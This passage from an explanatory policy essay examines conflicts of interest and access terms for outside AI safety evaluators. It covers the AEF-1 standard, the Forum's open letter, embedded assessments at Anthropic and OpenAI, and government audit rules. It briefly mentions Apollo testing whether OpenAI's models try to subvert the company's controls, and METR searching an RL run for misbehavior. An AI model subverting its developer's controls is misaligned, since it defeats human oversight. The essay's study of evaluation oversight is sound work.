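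Under AEF-1, the company under test must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor owns in the evaluator, any evaluation staff who currently work for the company or a direct competitor, and shares held by a spouse or dependent. Evaluators fill in the standard's checklist themselves. METR and Transluce have used the standard in published evaluations.

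The Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further, because it covers evaluators who work inside companies. More than 200 people have signed it, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As well as the conditions on outside business and on using several evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum members and other signatories ask that:

- evaluators get the same systems, data and physical spaces as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to employees one-on-one;
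- they can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter;
- they keep their funding, and have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, if their findings are unflattering;
- companies redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, customers' information, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.

An arrangement could meet the condition on redaction and still leave readers with a verdict they can't check. Anthropic's reason for removing most of METR's best evidence in November was that it could help other developers, and a company could plausibly call preventing that a critical interest in intellectual property.

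### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman's first post questioned the independence of the Forum's members, people involved in the project pointed to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman answered on 3 December 2026 with a list of gaps in it. The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly since.

Bak-Coleman's first objection concerns recent and future jobs. The question in AEF-1 is whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no, as METR did despite one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also cites a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, contributed to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. The Forum could close this gap by adding a look-back period and a question about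 job offers.

AEF-1 also doesn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor that Anthropic invested in. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment because of it. Goodfire's ties to OpenAI may matter more. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

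The standard's rule on family ties covers shares that a spouse, partner or dependent holds directly. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man gives his shares in a company to his sister, founds an evaluation organisation and then assesses that company. No specific question on the checklist would require him to disclose the gift, though hiding it would still break the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Checklists exist because people can easily interpret a general duty generously in their own case.

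Bak-Coleman doubts that AEF-1 can deal at all with the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, because they have nothing to report on a form until a company doesn't invite them back. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar point about METR, which can test unreleased models only because companies choose to allow it. The Forum's letter would protect evaluators against lawsuits and lost funding, but it doesn't explicitly protect them if a company declines to renew their access.

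The last objection is that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, and that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil investors used a charity to fund evaluators of oil companies. Requiring evaluators to disclose their large donors' known stakes would take little effort. It's much less clear how readers should use this information, since the donor may never have spoken to anyone who worked on the evaluation.

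### How medicine handles conflicts

Medical publishing has a much longer record of industry influence to learn from. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a conflict-of-interest policy about a page long. The general science journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, which would cover recent employment and consulting.

Rules for treatment guidelines are closer to what AI evaluators need, because a guideline, like a safety judgment, tells people what to do. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. That member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, a Goodfire researcher could help study an OpenAI model while someone without such a tie wrote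 the safety judgment.

Medical journals also rely mostly on authors to report their own conflicts of interest, so medicine hasn't solved the problem of dishonest disclosure. But disclosure does more good in medicine, because a doctor who distrusts one drug trial can often look for another. A reader who distrusts METR's assessment of an unreleased model usually has no other assessment to read.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

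In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* described outside assessments as a complement to member companies' own teams, to be used "where appropriate". The companies offered much more in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in became public. Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

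Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and they have company hardware and workspace. That comes close to the access the Forum's letter asks for. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

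The lack of a veto protects METR's verdict better than its evidence, as the redactions to its November assessment showed.

OpenAI has published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them as four areas of work and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But when the flaw is in the company's own testing, readers need to learn how bad the problem was before the fix, or they will overestimate how well the company finds such flaws by itself.

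In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI and METR agreed on the run beforehand. The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". AEF-1's question about current jobs does not cover such periods.

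Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

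Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what staff tell it in conversation. If, for example, an OpenAI researcher says that the team ignored a warning from its monitoring software, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether the statements that might embarrass it most are published.

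NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

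### What governments require or propose

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Existing commitments and laws differ in how much discretion they give AI companies.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in early December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to check those controls against.

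Illinois has gone further by passing a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is too infrequent for judging individual models, because a company can train and release several between audits.

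Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to test their riskiest models themselves and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. One acceptable way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company could in principle offer terms so poor that no good evaluator applies, but it would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

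The Code also requires elicitation to match what realistic attackers could achieve. This is the best feature of the EU's approach, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still give false reassurance by testing the model badly.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations, where the EU's AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a company's managerial, financial and operational influence. If the Office averaged the two scores, expertise could make up for a serious conflict of interest, because an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 1 for independence would get the same result as one with 5 for each. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this.

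Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Having no licence requirement would let new evaluators start quickly but would also remove an obvious way to keep out incompetent or overly compliant ones.

Two other proposals would change who pays for evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing them together and providing the initial money.

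For rules that only tell a company to get an audit, the table assumes that the company hires and pays the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee but accepts free computing | Readers, from METR's disclosures |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body yet |
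| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Readers, from Transluce's disclosures |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | No standard for auditors yet |
| Illinois law | The company | The company | The state, if it enforces the requirement of independence |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | The company | The AI Office, under its planned scoring system |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company | The company | No licensing body |
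| Clearinghouse | The company or the clearinghouse, from an accredited list | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| Common fund | The fund, under its eligibility rules | The companies jointly | The fund |

### Choosing between the designs

In most of these arrangements the company chooses the evaluator, a choice the Gujarat experiment took away from polluting factories. A common fund would stop one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding a fee, but if the companies ran the fund, an evaluator whose findings annoyed the whole industry could still worry about its funding. The clearinghouse looks better on this point, provided that it doesn't depend on the companies and can recheck the evaluators' work.

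A compulsory audit isn't necessarily useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A frontier audit law could fail in the same way if auditors checked only whether a company had followed its written safety policy, and not whether its tests could detect a dangerous model.

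Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because they have worked for the companies that make them. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* compares this with financial regulation, where expertise is so rare that some people will inevitably move between regulators and industry. The commenter would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their associations. That is fair when outsiders can see the evidence behind a decision, but it works badly when reports are heavily redacted.

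The earlier example of 1,000 models helps to show when it is worthwhile to exclude an evaluator with a conflict of interest. In that example, an unbiased evaluator cleared 20 of the 200 dangerous models and a biased one cleared 80. An unbiased but less skilled replacement that caught only 60% of the dangerous models would also clear 80. If the conflict has a one-in-ten chance of causing that much bias and otherwise causes none, the evaluator with the conflict clears 26 dangerous models on average. A replacement then has to catch more than 87% to do better.

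It makes sense to exclude people only for ties they can easily end, such as shares or current job talks. Former employees of a developer could instead disclose that tie and follow the cardiologists' rule against voting. A former OpenAI engineer could then help elicit a model's abilities without deciding whether it is safe.

Deep access makes outside evaluators more dependent on the company. A team that works in the company's offices for months, on its computers, gets to know the staff and may come to see problems as they do. The team also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. But the company's own testers have all these ties and a salary as well, and outsiders without access can miss a danger that is plain from the training records. Keeping evaluators out would therefore be the wrong way to deal with the risk of dependence.

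Nuclear power offers a better model, and Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's letter borrows from it. US nuclear plants have resident inspectors who work on site every day. The regulator employs them and limits how long they stay at one plant, and the operator has to let them in. AI companies could copy the time limit now by replacing part of each embedded team every year. But they can't create a legal right of entry by themselves, and without one, OpenAI and Anthropic can choose not to invite an evaluator back.
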